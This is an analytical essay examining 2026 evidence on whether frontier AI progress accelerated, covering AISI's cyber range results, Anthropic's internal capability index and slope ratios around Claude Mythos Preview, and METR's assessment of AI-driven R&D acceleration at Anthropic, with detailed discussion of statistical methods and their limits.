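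The difference between the checkpoints on The Last Ones is weak evidence by itself. If both had the same chance of success, two sets of ten attempts would differ by at least this much about 37% of the time. The first successes on Cooling Tower make it more likely that the improvement is real. AISI concluded that notable jumps in capability don't always require a new release. This complicates fitting a trend line, which normally uses one score and one date per model.

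The ranges avoid two problems with the narrow suite, because models get up to 100 million tokens and even the newer checkpoint did not succeed every time. Results on the ranges also suggest that the step in April was more than an artefact of the six long tasks. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, which covers the first checkpoint, describes continued improvement on capture-the-flag tasks and significant improvement on the ranges.

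But the ranges can't confirm a doubling time. There are only two, so AISI doesn't calculate horizons from them. AISI also designed them to test related skills on the same models, and the networks had no active defenders. The ranges are good evidence that the newest models were better than earlier ones, but this is a much weaker claim than saying progress had permanently sped up.

### What AISI learned after May

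In May, AISI concluded that it was too early to tell whether the step up marked a new, lasting pace. Its later work on token budgets allows a rough estimate of the step's size. Based on models released up to April 2026, the frontier horizon at 2.5 million tokens was about 2 hours. That is about three times the roughly 40 minutes it would have reached by early April if it had doubled every 4.7 months from Sonnet 4.5's 16 minutes. The comparison is approximate because the fitting methods may have differed and Sonnet 4.5 may not have been exactly on the earlier trend. In July, AISI called the jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 some of the largest it had observed since it began testing.

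At the end of the year, AISI reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that two OpenAI models had completed a harder range called Zero Energy. The range simulates a company network with stronger security and no deliberately planted route to the goal. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 of its completed runs. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. A setup error gave the models more access at the start than AISI intended, which probably made the exercise easier.

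These results make it harder to dismiss the April scores as a measurement error, because Zero Energy does not use the six long tasks. They are much weaker evidence about the rate of progress, because a small improvement can take a model from no successes to only successes when an exercise has many steps that all have to work. With 30 such steps, raising the success rate at each step from 90% to 99% raises the share of runs a model finishes from 4% to 74%.

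AISI's forecasting record may be more informative. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy”* reports that cyber capabilities progressed faster in 2026 than AISI had forecast, even though AISI kept raising its forecasts during the year. A one-off jump should surprise forecasters only once, because they can then forecast from the new level. Repeated surprises in the same direction fit a change of slope better, although a series of separate jumps could also repeatedly surprise forecasters who adjust too slowly.

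By December, AISI was more confident than in May that the faster progress was continuing. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes AISI's view that there was "currently no evidence to suggest that this acceleration in cyber capabilities will slow down". The statement doesn't include a new doubling time. Estimating one for the period since April would require timed tasks long enough for the newest models to fail some of them.

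## Claude Mythos Preview: a jump whose size depends on where the trend is split

Anthropic also found that Claude Mythos Preview broke a trend, this time among the company's own models. The model's *System Card* (2026), a report on its capabilities and safety released with it on 7 April, gives slope ratios between 1.86 and 4.3, depending on where the analyst puts the breakpoint. A ratio of 1.86 means that Anthropic's models improved almost twice as fast after the breakpoint as before it.

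The range matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up AI research, and gives doubling the pace of progress as an example. The company uses the trend mainly to rule this out, since AI can't be making Anthropic's models improve faster if they aren't improving faster. If they are, the company has to find out why.

### An index built mostly from internal benchmarks

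Anthropic computes its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which it calls the Anthropic ECI (AECI). The AECI applies the same statistical method to different data, covering about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public dataset, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal to Anthropic.

Only a few models and benchmarks link the internal results to the public ones. Small errors in those links can shift scores that rest on internal benchmarks relative to other scores. Anthropic therefore warns against comparing AECI scores with public ECI scores. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, scores 155.2 on the public index but about 152.5 on the AECI.

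Anthropic considers the choice of benchmarks its greatest source of uncertainty. It used the capability benchmarks it regularly tracks, and a different reasonable selection could make Mythos Preview look stronger or weaker. A company is also likely to track the skills it is trying to improve, so the AECI may rise faster than an index of untargeted skills would.

Mythos Preview's capability score is especially uncertain because most of the benchmarks are too easy for it. If a benchmark's sharpness (a in Epoch AI's formula) is 0.2, a model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%, and a model 5 points stronger scores 73%. On the same benchmark, a model 15 points above the difficulty scores 95%, and one 20 points above it scores 98%. At that level, a 5-point difference in capability changes the result by 3 percentage points instead of 23, and a few faulty questions can hide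 a difference that small.

To estimate this uncertainty, Anthropic recalculated the index 100 times, each time with a random 80% of the benchmarks, and reported the middle 95% of the results. These intervals may be too narrow. A simple average varies only about half as much across random 80% subsamples as across entirely new sets of benchmarks. Unless Anthropic corrected for this, the true uncertainty about its models' scores could be twice as large as the error bars show.

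### How one high point produces many ratios

Anthropic took the best-scoring configuration of each model, kept only the models that set a new record, and fitted two straight lines, one before a breakpoint and one after it. It tried a breakpoint at each of the three models before Mythos Preview. With the break at Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, the slope rises from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a ratio of 1.86. With the break at Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, it rises from 15.7 to 67.4, a ratio of 4.3. The remaining breakpoint gives a ratio between these two.

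The ratio grows as the breakpoint moves later because the same rise then has to fit into less time. If the last model is J points above the old line, the old slope is s points a year, and the breakpoint is T years before the last model, a second line that starts on the old one and ends at the last model gives

slope ratio = 1 + J/(sT)

Anthropic gave figures for J and s when it released Claude Opus 4.7, nine days after Mythos Preview. A line through the eight record-setting models up to Opus 4.6 rose 13.6 points a year, and Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above it. The table applies these figures to four possible breakpoints.

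| Breakpoint | Days before Mythos Preview | Slope afterwards, points a year | Slope ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year earlier | 365 | 19.4 | 1.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 134 | 29.4 | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 61 | 48.3 | 3.6 |
| One month earlier | 30 | 84.2 | 6.2 |

The models are the same in every row. For a break at Opus 4.5, a least-squares line also has to pass near Opus 4.6. If Opus 4.6 is exactly on the old line, this lowers the ratio from 2.2 to 1.9, close to the published 1.86. For a break at Opus 4.6, the published ratio is 4.3, higher than the 3.6 in the table. If the two lines meet at the breakpoint, the published ratio implies that Mythos Preview was 8.6 points above the old line instead of 5.8. Anthropic recalculates every score when it adds a model, which may explain part of the difference.

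A rate of 67.4 points a year is also hard to take literally. The scale assigns 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, and Anthropic's best score by July 2026 was 162.1, a gain of about 32 points in two years. The annual rate is so high only because it is calculated from a single rise over two months.

Uncertainty in the score affects the ratio as much as the choice of breakpoint does. Anthropic's later interval for Claude Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, extends about 4 points on either side of the estimate. If Mythos Preview's score were off by up to that much, the ratio for a break at Opus 4.6 could be anywhere from 1.8 to 5.3.

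The size of the jump also depends on the release date used. *How good is Mythos?*, by the blogger pointestimate, notes that trend charts date other models by their general release, whereas Mythos Preview was released only to selected partners. If its date were two months later, it would be 3.5 points above the old line, and the ratio for a break at Opus 4.6 would fall from 3.6 to 1.8. Dating every model by its first internal use would be fairer, but companies seldom publish those dates. Anthropic did publish one for Mythos Preview, which its staff began using widely on 24 February.

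Anthropic tested the result by removing families of benchmarks and groups of models. It also recalculated the index as it would have looked at each earlier release, to check whether every new model had looked like a break in the trend when it was released. It concluded that the trend had bent upwards, but that the size of the bend varied considerably between these analyses. That conclusion is reasonable, since nearly all the evidence for the second slope comes from one model.

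### What could have caused the bend

Anthropic gave four reasons for thinking that AI had not doubled its pace of progress. One was that the people behind the gains it could identify confirmed in interviews that they had made them without significant help from AI. Anthropic calls this its most direct evidence but also the hardest to support publicly, because the research is secret.

Another reason was that any AI help in building Mythos Preview would have come from earlier models, so the bend can't measure what Mythos Preview itself contributes to research.

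The third reason concerned productivity. Anthropic's technical staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI. But research also needs computing power to test ideas at scale, and Anthropic calculated that this uplift would less than double the pace of overall progress. Doubling it would take an uplift roughly ten times larger. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, doubts even the fourfold figure, because software engineers have greatly overestimated such gains before. He cites an estimate of 1.6 times, which would make overall progress only about 1.2 times as fast.

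Anthropic followed up on early claims that Mythos Preview had made major research contributions on its own. The contributions were real, but either they were smaller than they first seemed or the model had carried out an approach that a person had specified.

All four reasons concern the cause of the bend and leave open how long the faster pace will last. People can make one research advance that helps once, or a series that keeps progress fast. Anthropic said it did not know whether later models would continue the new trend.

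Outside analysts put more weight on the model's size. Mythos Preview belongs to a new class above Anthropic's Opus models, and Todd infers from its price, about five times higher, that it may be about five times larger. An unusually large training run would produce capabilities sooner than they would otherwise have arrived. Anthropic couldn't easily repeat that, because another fivefold increase would require a model 25 times the size of Opus.

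Todd considers this explanation plausible, but thinks it's also plausible that the score was a fluke or that Anthropic had caught up with its competitors. He also lists two explanations under which progress would stay fast: the model may have learned general skills for long tasks that will keep producing gains, or AI may already be speeding up AI research. He thinks these are less likely but doesn't rule them out.

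### Near the trend on one measure, far above it on another

According to pointestimate, Mythos Preview was 5 to 7 months ahead of Anthropic's own trend on the AECI, but only 1 to 2 months ahead of the trend across all companies.

Epoch AI had not published a score for Mythos Preview, so pointestimate estimated one in three ways. The first used Epoch AI's public code and the benchmark results in the system card, and gave 160.35, about one month ahead of the trend. The second replaced a flawed software benchmark with a better one and added a few other benchmarks, and gave 161.5, two months ahead. The third converted the AECI score to the public scale, based on models with scores on both scales, and gave 161. The uncertainty ranges ran from about one month behind the trend to four and a half months ahead.

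The third estimate is the most informative because it starts from the same AECI score that looked like a large jump. A different mix of benchmarks therefore can't be the main reason the estimates differ. Most of the difference comes from the models used for comparison. If a company has been 4 points behind the overall frontier and then catches up, its new model is 4 points above the company's own trend but on the overall trend. Opus 4.6 was probably a little behind the overall trend in February. Converting to the public scale also shrinks the jump between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, from about 8 points on the AECI to about 6.

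The conversion may also contain an error. Todd had heard that Anthropic set the scale with a later version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet than Epoch AI used, and that this made Anthropic's scores too high. Such an error could distort comparisons with the public index, but it couldn't change the slope ratios, because rescaling the index multiplies both slopes by the same factor.

The cyber results differ even more. In May 2026, pointestimate pooled several cyber evaluations and found Mythos Preview less than a month ahead of the trend. A month later, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks into one index and put the model about seven months ahead. The table lists these and other estimates.

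| Measure | Months ahead of trend |
|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 10 |
| Epoch AI's cyber index | 7 |
| AECI, compared with Anthropic's models only | 5 to 7 |
| SWE-bench Pro (harder software repairs) | 3 |
| Public ECI, estimated | 1 to 2 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (academic questions), no web search | 1.2 |
| Pooled cyber evaluations, May 2026 | 0.75 |
| CyberGym (reproducing known software flaws) | about 0 |

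The disagreement over cyber skills arose partly because evaluators had tested two versions of the model. Epoch AI found that the early checkpoint was very close to GPT-5.5 and that the version released in April was much stronger. AISI's tests of the April version came out only after the first comparisons.

Benchmark ceilings also explain part of the disagreement over the size of the jump. pointestimate considered CyberGym the strongest evidence against a large jump, since Mythos Preview scored 83.1%, GPT-5.5 scored 81.8% and both were close to the trend. But Epoch AI suspects that CyberGym is essentially saturated, partly because some of its descriptions are too vague to identify the right flaw, and a saturated benchmark is poor evidence that the lead was small. Much of the lead on Epoch AI's index comes from newer and harder tests, including two that require models to turn a known flaw into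 a working attack. The seven-month estimate is still imprecise, with a 90% interval from 3 to 13 months.

What counts as a pass can also make the same difference in ability look large or small. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 describes a test in which models attack a component of the Firefox browser. Opus 4.8 gained at least partial control in 68.8% of attempts and Mythos Preview in 86.8%, a moderate lead. But Opus 4.8 produced a complete working attack in 8.8% of attempts, compared with 70.8% for Mythos Preview. For the same attempts, an index based on complete attacks would show a much larger jump than one that also counted partial success.

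SWE-bench Verified has the opposite problem. Scores had barely moved for almost a year, so any improvement counted as many months of progress on that trend. OpenAI had also found faults in 82 of the 500 problems that could make correct solutions fail. Mythos Preview scored 93.9%, so it must have passed more than half of them. pointestimate suspects that it had memorised some solutions, while Anthropic maintains that memorisation is not the main reason for the gains. Either way, the ten-month lead is weak evidence about the pace of progress.

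### The models that followed

Anthropic released Opus 4.7 on 16 April and acknowledged that it was weaker than Mythos Preview (Axios, *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos*, 2026). Opus 4.7 scored 1.0 point above the pre-Mythos line on the AECI, close enough that Anthropic described it as on the trend.

Opus 4.8 followed on 28 May. Anthropic gave it a score of 155.5, based on 11 evaluations, compared with 25 for earlier launches. On the same 11 evaluations, Opus 4.7 scored 154.1 and Mythos Preview scored 158.3. At the old rate of 13.6 points a year, the Opus models should have gained 1.6 points in the six weeks between the two releases, and they gained 1.4.

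These results also show that score differences within one version of the index are more trustworthy than differences between versions. Mythos Preview scored about 161 on the April chart, almost 3 points higher than in May. But its lead over Opus 4.7 was 4.2 points in May, close to the 4.5 points implied by the two models' distances from the line in April.

In July, Claude Opus 5 became the first Opus model above the old trend. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports a score of 162.1, with an interval from 158.0 to 167.3. Mythos 5, released in June, scored 161.3 in the same version of the index. Opus 5 scored 6.6 points higher than Opus 4.8 had eight weeks earlier. At the old rate, the gain would have been about 2 points. The Opus scores come from different versions of the index, and Opus 4.8's is based on 11 evaluations, so the gain may be some points larger or smaller.

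Anthropic did not interpret this as a further change of slope, though it called the picture inconclusive. Opus 5 had only reached the level of the Mythos models. The company's best score rose by 0.8 points over 45 days from June to July. It would have risen by 1.7 points at the old rate and by 3.6 at the rate of 28.8 points a year that Anthropic fitted after Opus 4.5.

### Do smaller models count against a change of slope?

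Anthropic's rule leaves Opus 4.7, 4.8 and 5 out of the frontier, so they don't affect the slope ratio. Opus 4.7 and 4.8 scored below Mythos Preview. Opus 5 had the nominally highest score, but Anthropic could not statistically distinguish it from Mythos 5's.

The rule also allows the size of the models in the trend to change. Anthropic distinguishes Sonnet, Opus and Mythos classes, and the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 describes that model as Anthropic's most capable Sonnet even though it does not advance the frontier. No Mythos-class model existed before April 2026, so the earlier trend line covers only the smaller classes. If the first model of a larger class sets a record, the bend in the trend combines the gain from size with any change in how fast models of a given size improve.

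Opus 4.7 and 4.8 are more relevant to the second of these than Mythos Preview is. They continued the series of models that had formed the old trend line and stayed on that line, which is evidence against a general speed-up at Anthropic before June. In *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, the blogger thezvi similarly takes Opus 4.7 as a sign that Mythos Preview was above the trend because of its extra size.

However, the timing weakens this evidence. Opus 4.7 came out nine days after Mythos Preview, and Anthropic had probably settled most of its training before it could apply lessons from the larger model. If the cause was a research advance that reached the Mythos class first, the Opus models would probably stay on the old trend line for a while and then jump.

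That is roughly what happened. If size alone explained the jump, Opus 5 would have stayed on the old trend line, provided it was about as large as earlier Opus models. Its rise is better explained by methods spreading from one class to the other, or by Anthropic using the larger model to train the smaller one. thezvi notes in *Claude Opus 5* that the model is faster than Claude Fable 5, the general-release version of Mythos 5, and costs half as much, which suggests that it is still the smaller model. In the spring, the smaller models were evidence against a lasting speed-up. By July they had jumped too, so that evidence was much weaker.

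Comparing Mythos models with each other avoids the problem of size. The table extends three possible rates from Mythos Preview to Mythos 5, released 63 days later, and to Opus 5, which reached the same level as Mythos 5 after another 45 days. The last column gives two differences because Mythos Preview, the starting point, scored about 161 in April's version of the index and 158.3 in May's.

| Later model | Expected gain at the old rate (13.6 a year) | After a break at Opus 4.5 (28.8 a year) | After a break at Opus 4.6 (67.4 a year) | Reported gain |
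|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 2.3 | 5.0 | 11.6 | 0.3 or 3.0 |
| Opus 5 | 4.0 | 8.5 | 19.9 | 1.1 or 3.8 |

The steepest rate fits neither model, even allowing for errors of 4 points in each score. The old rate fits both best, which favours a one-off jump in April. The middle rate is harder to exclude because the 3.0-point gain to Mythos 5 is only 2 points less than that rate would give, well within the uncertainty.

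If the errors in two scores are independent, the difference between them is uncertain by almost 6 points either way. Projections at the old and middle rates take about four and a half months to diverge by that much. Mythos 5.1, released on 1 September, was the first Mythos model to come out long enough after Mythos Preview to distinguish the two rates. It should score 5 or 6 points more than Mythos Preview at the old rate and almost 12 more at the middle one. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model says it advances the frontier in coding, knowledge work and problem-solving, but it should do so at either rate.

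## METR's assessment of Anthropic: what unreleased models add

By the summer of 2026, Anthropic's released models were still too few and too close together to show whether Mythos Preview was a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, also includes newer models that Anthropic had not released. It estimates that the company's AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before.

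### Eleven weeks of access

METR staff studied Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October. The team was equivalent to 2.5 full-time people, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). Anthropic gave them benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on the computing power and efficiency of each part of training, staff surveys and records of code output, and METR held about 15 interviews. METR did not test the unreleased models itself and had not asked to, as Brinsa notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), so the scores are Anthropic's own.

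Anthropic could decline requests for data and remove any non-public information from the report. It removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, because the details could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say where they depended on the removed material. METR acknowledged that the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal, and that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations.

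### An estimate and a judgement

The 1.9 is the ratio of the newer slope in AECI scores to the older one, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. On the chart, the newer slope is about 29 points a year, which implies that the older one was about 15.

METR also made a broader judgement based on both the scores and the removed evidence. Most of the staff on the project think that in October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. This range is wider than the interval around 1.9, and it reflects the opinions of staff who disagreed among themselves, not a statistical calculation.

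The ratio of 1.9 is very close to the 1.86 that Anthropic published in April for a break at Claude Opus 4.5, when nearly all the evidence for a steeper slope came from Mythos Preview. Adding six months of further models has barely changed that ratio, but the ratio of 4.3 from a break at Claude Opus 4.6 now looks far too high.

The exact date of the break also matters less as more time passes after it. Suppose the old rate was 15 points a year and a model from 1 October 2026 is 13.5 points above the old line. If the break was on 1 October 2025, the ratio of the new rate to the old is 1.9. Moving the break to the release of Opus 4.5 gives 2.1, and moving it to Opus 4.6 gives 2.4. In April, moving it from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 had more than doubled the ratio.

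### What the interval leaves out

Brinsa explains that the interval of 1.5 to 2.8 covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The list of models is held fixed, so the interval doesn't reflect how much the result depends on a few of them. It also doesn't account for the fact that an analyst may have picked October 2025 because scores seemed to rise faster after it, which would make the change look more certain than it is.

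When METR varied the assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, the ratio ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. Most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well. A ratio of 1.1 would mean that progress had hardly sped up.

A simple case shows why this assumption matters so much. Suppose a company's best model passes 50% of the tasks in a set, then 80% a year later and 95% a year after that. To convert these scores into capability, an analyst has to assume how many tasks there are at each level of difficulty:

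| Assumed distribution of task difficulty | Second year's progress relative to the first |
|---|---|
| Logistic | 1.12 |
| Normal | 0.95 |
| Even, with the same number of tasks at every level | 0.50 |

The passes and failures are the same in every row. With a logistic distribution, very hard tasks are relatively common and widely spread out, so a model has to improve a lot to get from 80% to 95%. With an even distribution, going from 80% to 95% takes half as much improvement as going from 50% to 80%.

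An index built from hundreds of benchmarks is less sensitive than this, because models score in the middle of the range on some benchmarks when they are near the top on others. But the newest models are near the top of many benchmarks, where the assumption matters most. The range of 1.1 to 2.9 is therefore a better guide to what the scores can establish than the narrower interval.

### Why newer models count against a jump alone

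The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three recent unreleased models, using codenames that Anthropic made up for the report. Anthropic finished training Model 2 in July, Model 3 in August and September, and Model 4 in September and October.

METR considers a lasting change in the rate of progress more plausible than a single jump at Mythos Preview, because scores kept rising with the newer unreleased models. Without them, the results would still be consistent with a single jump followed by progress at the old rate. Opus 5, for example, was only 1 to 4 points above Mythos Preview after three and a half months, and the old rate would have given 4.

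The table shows how far models would be above the old trend under three patterns, again with an old rate of 15 points a year. The first two patterns include a 6-point jump in month 6, roughly when Mythos Preview came out. The third has no jump, and its slope changes in October 2025. The last column gives the ratio an analyst would get by fitting a line that bends in October 2025 but can't jump, using models from months 2, 4, 6, 8, 10, 11 and 12.

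| Pattern | Gap to the old line after 6 months | After 9 months | After 12 months | Ratio from a bend-only fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jump, then the old rate | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 1.5 |
| Jump, then 1.63 times the old rate | 6.0 | 8.4 | 10.7 | 1.7 |
| 1.9 times the old rate from the start | 6.8 | 10.1 | 13.5 | 1.9 |

After six months, the three patterns are less than a point apart. After a year, a jump alone leaves models 7.5 points below the steady faster trend, more than the error of about 4 points in a single score. The internal models help mainly because they extend the period after Mythos Preview, and several are late enough for the patterns to have separated.

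The last column also shows that a high ratio isn't enough to rule out a jump. In the first row, the slope doesn't change after the jump, yet the bend-only fit gives a ratio of 1.5. That fit wouldn't look bad, because every model would be within about 2.5 points of the fitted line.

How the ratio changes as models arrive is more informative. After a jump alone, later models pull the ratio down, because they stay the same distance above the old line while the fitted line keeps climbing away from it. In the example, the ratio falls from 1.52 with the models up to month 10 to 1.47 with all seven. By contrast, adding the newer internal models raised Anthropic's ratio to 1.9, from about 1.7 in the system card for Claude Haiku 5.5.

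That is modest evidence for a change of slope. The difference of 0.2 is small compared with the interval, and the two estimates share most of their data. The first estimate was already high, so adding the internal models did not change the conclusion much for people who already believed the slope had changed, though it mattered more for those who believed in a jump.

### A jump and a steeper slope together

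A jump could still have contributed. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, redrew METR's chart in several ways with the help of an AI model. One version leaves out the smaller Sonnet models and allows both a jump at Mythos Preview and a new slope afterwards. In that version, the new slope is 1.63 times the old one.

dprkay expected a large jump because Mythos Preview was so much better than Opus 4.7, which came out nine days later. A bend-only line has no way to represent that. Any real jump goes into its slope, so the ratio comes out too high as a description of how fast models have improved since.

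In another version, the slope changes ten weeks after staff first had an early version of Mythos Preview, and the ratio is 1.69. The delay allows time for researchers to learn to use the new model and to train the models they then work on. dprkay points out that without such a delay, the extra speed would have to come from an earlier model, such as Opus 4.5.

These refits agree with METR that the slope has changed and differ mainly on how much. The gap between 1.63 and 1.9 is well inside every range METR gives. In the table above, the two patterns are only 2.8 points apart after a year, so even Model 4 could provide little evidence about which is right. A line with a jump also has one more parameter than a bend-only line, and dprkay does not test whether the better fit justifies the extra parameter.

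The choice does affect forecasts, though. If the old rate was 15 points a year, the forecast gain over the next year is 24 points under the jump-and-slope version and 29 under METR's. dprkay suspects that both are partly right, with progress at about 1.5 times the old rate for much of 2026 and about twice the old rate more recently. A dozen or so scores with errors of several points are not enough to test this, because it would require estimating two changes of slope within a year.

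The Opus models alone give an even steeper line, rising 34.8 points a year against 27 to 29 for the Mythos models. These rates can't both last, since the smaller Opus models would soon overtake the larger Mythos models. dprkay takes this as a sign that Anthropic is training its Opus models on the output of its Mythos models, which lets them catch up. A fit that mixes both families therefore includes some progress that will stop once the gap closes.

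### Did Anthropic speed up late?

A November 2026 post in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a blogger's running thread, interprets the same bend differently. It accepts that Anthropic's slope roughly doubled in late 2025, and says the doubling is also visible on the public ECI, without internal models. But it connects the change to the industry-wide speed-up of 2024, which Epoch AI found roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models.

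According to nostalgebraist, that earlier speed-up was OpenAI's. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast and overtook the rest to become the frontier, while Anthropic's own trend did not change in 2024. Anthropic's rate of improvement roughly doubled about a year later, and it caught up. On this account, each company sped up once, and the frontier is not moving four times as fast as it did before 2024. If large-scale reasoning training explains OpenAI's speed-up, the same cause could explain Anthropic's later one.

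The industry-wide data fit this fairly well. The record scores set by reasoning models rose by a steady 14 points a year up to June 2026, with no clear second break, even though Anthropic's own models had been improving faster for months. We would expect this while a company is catching up, because its pace sets the pace of the frontier only once it leads. If Anthropic keeps both its lead and its faster pace, the public index should soon rise faster too.

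METR also warns that Anthropic's growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later rate look fast by comparison. Evaluating more new models would not correct this. If the 2023–2025 slope was a fifth below the company's normal pace, the later rate would be 1.5 times that normal pace instead of 1.9 times.

Some of METR's other findings count against the late-arrival argument, or at least suggest that it doesn't explain everything. METR saw signs that some growth rates had risen further in recent months, whereas a single late doubling would have produced a steady rate after the break. METR was also confident that training compute had not begun to grow faster. That would rule out a simple increase in spending on reasoning, but Anthropic could have moved existing computing power to reasoning from other kinds of training.

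gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, made a similar argument about OpenAI. On 24 November, METR published an analysis of a sharp bend in OpenAI's results from pretraining, the first phase of training, in which a model learns from large amounts of text. gw argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up this phase for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. Progress of that kind looks like a new slope for a few months and then slows down. Both arguments concern a single company, and companies fall behind and catch up more often than a whole industry does. A change in one company's slope is therefore weaker evidence of lasting acceleration than the same change in the frontier would be.

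### What caused the change

A trend line can't identify the cause of the acceleration, so METR relied on its interviews and other internal data. It judged that AI probably accounted for most of the acceleration by October 2026, roughly 80% by its subjective estimate, but that other factors had played a large part in late 2025. If AI accounts for 80% of a rise in the rate of progress from 1 to 1.9, AI alone has made progress about 1.7 times as fast. Anthropic's staff did not agree on the share, according to EconoTimes, and METR gave little weight to informal polls in which they put their own productivity gain at about 12 times. *Grendel1209's Shortform* (2026) objects that OpenAI has models nearly as good and should be seeing a similar effect. OpenAI's researchers use far more AI than they did in July, but the number of experiments each of them runs has almost stopped rising.

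### Progress on tasks that a computer can check

Because the AECI mostly covers tasks with checkable answers, METR limits its conclusion to well-specified tasks. METR also cautions, according to EconoTimes, that developers may have fitted their models too closely to the benchmarks. If either problem has grown since October 2025, it could raise the ratio, but a problem that has stayed the same size affects both slopes and mostly cancels out.

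*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, an essay from November 2026, argues that the gap between benchmarks and real work is growing. It uses OpenAI's data on tasks that the company's researchers gave to AI. The length of the tasks that AI could complete with an 80% success rate grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's time horizons had predicted.

This supports METR's caveat but provides little evidence about the size of Anthropic's speed-up. The essay uses hardly any data from Anthropic, which has published less of it, and five months at another company can't show whether real work at Anthropic sped up after October 2025. Testing that would require a set of open-ended tasks, graded by people, on which Anthropic's models had scores from before and after the break.

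METR says it may also have underestimated the acceleration, citing evidence that AECI scores have at times grown more slowly than the models' real-world effects.

### Checkpoints are not separate models

Internal models add points to a trend, but not all of those points are independent. On METR's chart, Model 2 and an early version of Model 3 have the same dates as two public models. dprkay infers that each pair consists of two checkpoints of one underlying model, saved at different stages of its later training.

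Such pairs share most of their training and probably most of their errors. Averaging two scores reduces the error by 29% if their errors are independent, but by only 5% if the errors have a correlation of 0.8. Counting the pair as two independent models therefore makes the interval too narrow. A leave-one-out analysis should remove the two together.

The internal checkpoints scored 1.6 to 1.7 points above their public counterparts, which is about three weeks of progress at the new rate. The difference is small, but if the earlier models are all public versions, it affects only the end of the series. Raising the end of a one-year trend line by 1.7 points adds about 0.1 to the ratio, which could account for half of its rise from 1.7 to 1.9.

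How a company decides which checkpoints to include also matters. If five checkpoints are equally capable and each score has an independent error with a standard deviation of 2 points, the highest of the five scores will be 2.3 points too high on average. The effect would be smaller if the errors were correlated. A public release also involves some selection, but a company has many more internal versions to choose from.

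METR also learned of an unreleased model from 2022, which extends the series further back. If the fit includes it, this one model could greatly affect the old slope, as GPT-4 did among the non-reasoning models.

### Which date belongs to an unreleased model?

Brinsa reports that, in place of a release date, METR used the day an unreleased model became available to most of Anthropic's staff. Anthropic might have finished training the model weeks earlier, and a public version might follow weeks later or never.

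This choice is sensible as long as every model on the chart is dated the same way. Staff began using Mythos Preview widely 42 days before its release, and a lag that long can distort the slope if the analyst mixes the two kinds of date. Suppose staff got access to two models exactly a year apart, and the second scores 29 points more. If the analyst dates the first by its release, 42 days after staff got it, and the second by staff access, the gap shrinks to 323 days and the slope rises from 29 to almost 33 points a year. The ratio would then be 2.1 instead of 1.9.

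Dating models by when staff first got access to them also removes a distortion that affects trends in released models. If a company starts to hold its models back for longer, perhaps to finish safety work, its released models will appear to improve more slowly than its research does. Internal dates show the pace of the research, but they are less useful for judging what the public or competing companies can use, and they can't be compared directly with trends based on release dates, such as Epoch AI's.

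### Results that outsiders can't recompute

Anyone can refit the lines on METR's chart, and dprkay's refit is a useful alternative. But nobody outside Anthropic can recompute the scores, because most of the benchmarks are internal and the newest models are unavailable. METR did not run the benchmarks itself. An independent group with its own tasks could have checked whether Model 4's lead over Mythos Preview is as large as it is on the AECI.

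ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) includes a reply from Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions and accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He defended the redactions, saying the details are commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to speed up, which would increase the risks METR is worried about. That may be a good reason to withhold training methods, but it less clearly justifies withholding how the ratio changes when particular models or checkpoints are left out.

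The lack of detail matters because Anthropic's safety policy uses a doubling of the pace of progress as an example of dramatic acceleration. In August, the company publicly reported that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version was less certain, giving a central estimate just under 2 and describing a figure above 2 as plausible. METR calculated that one of the company's indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

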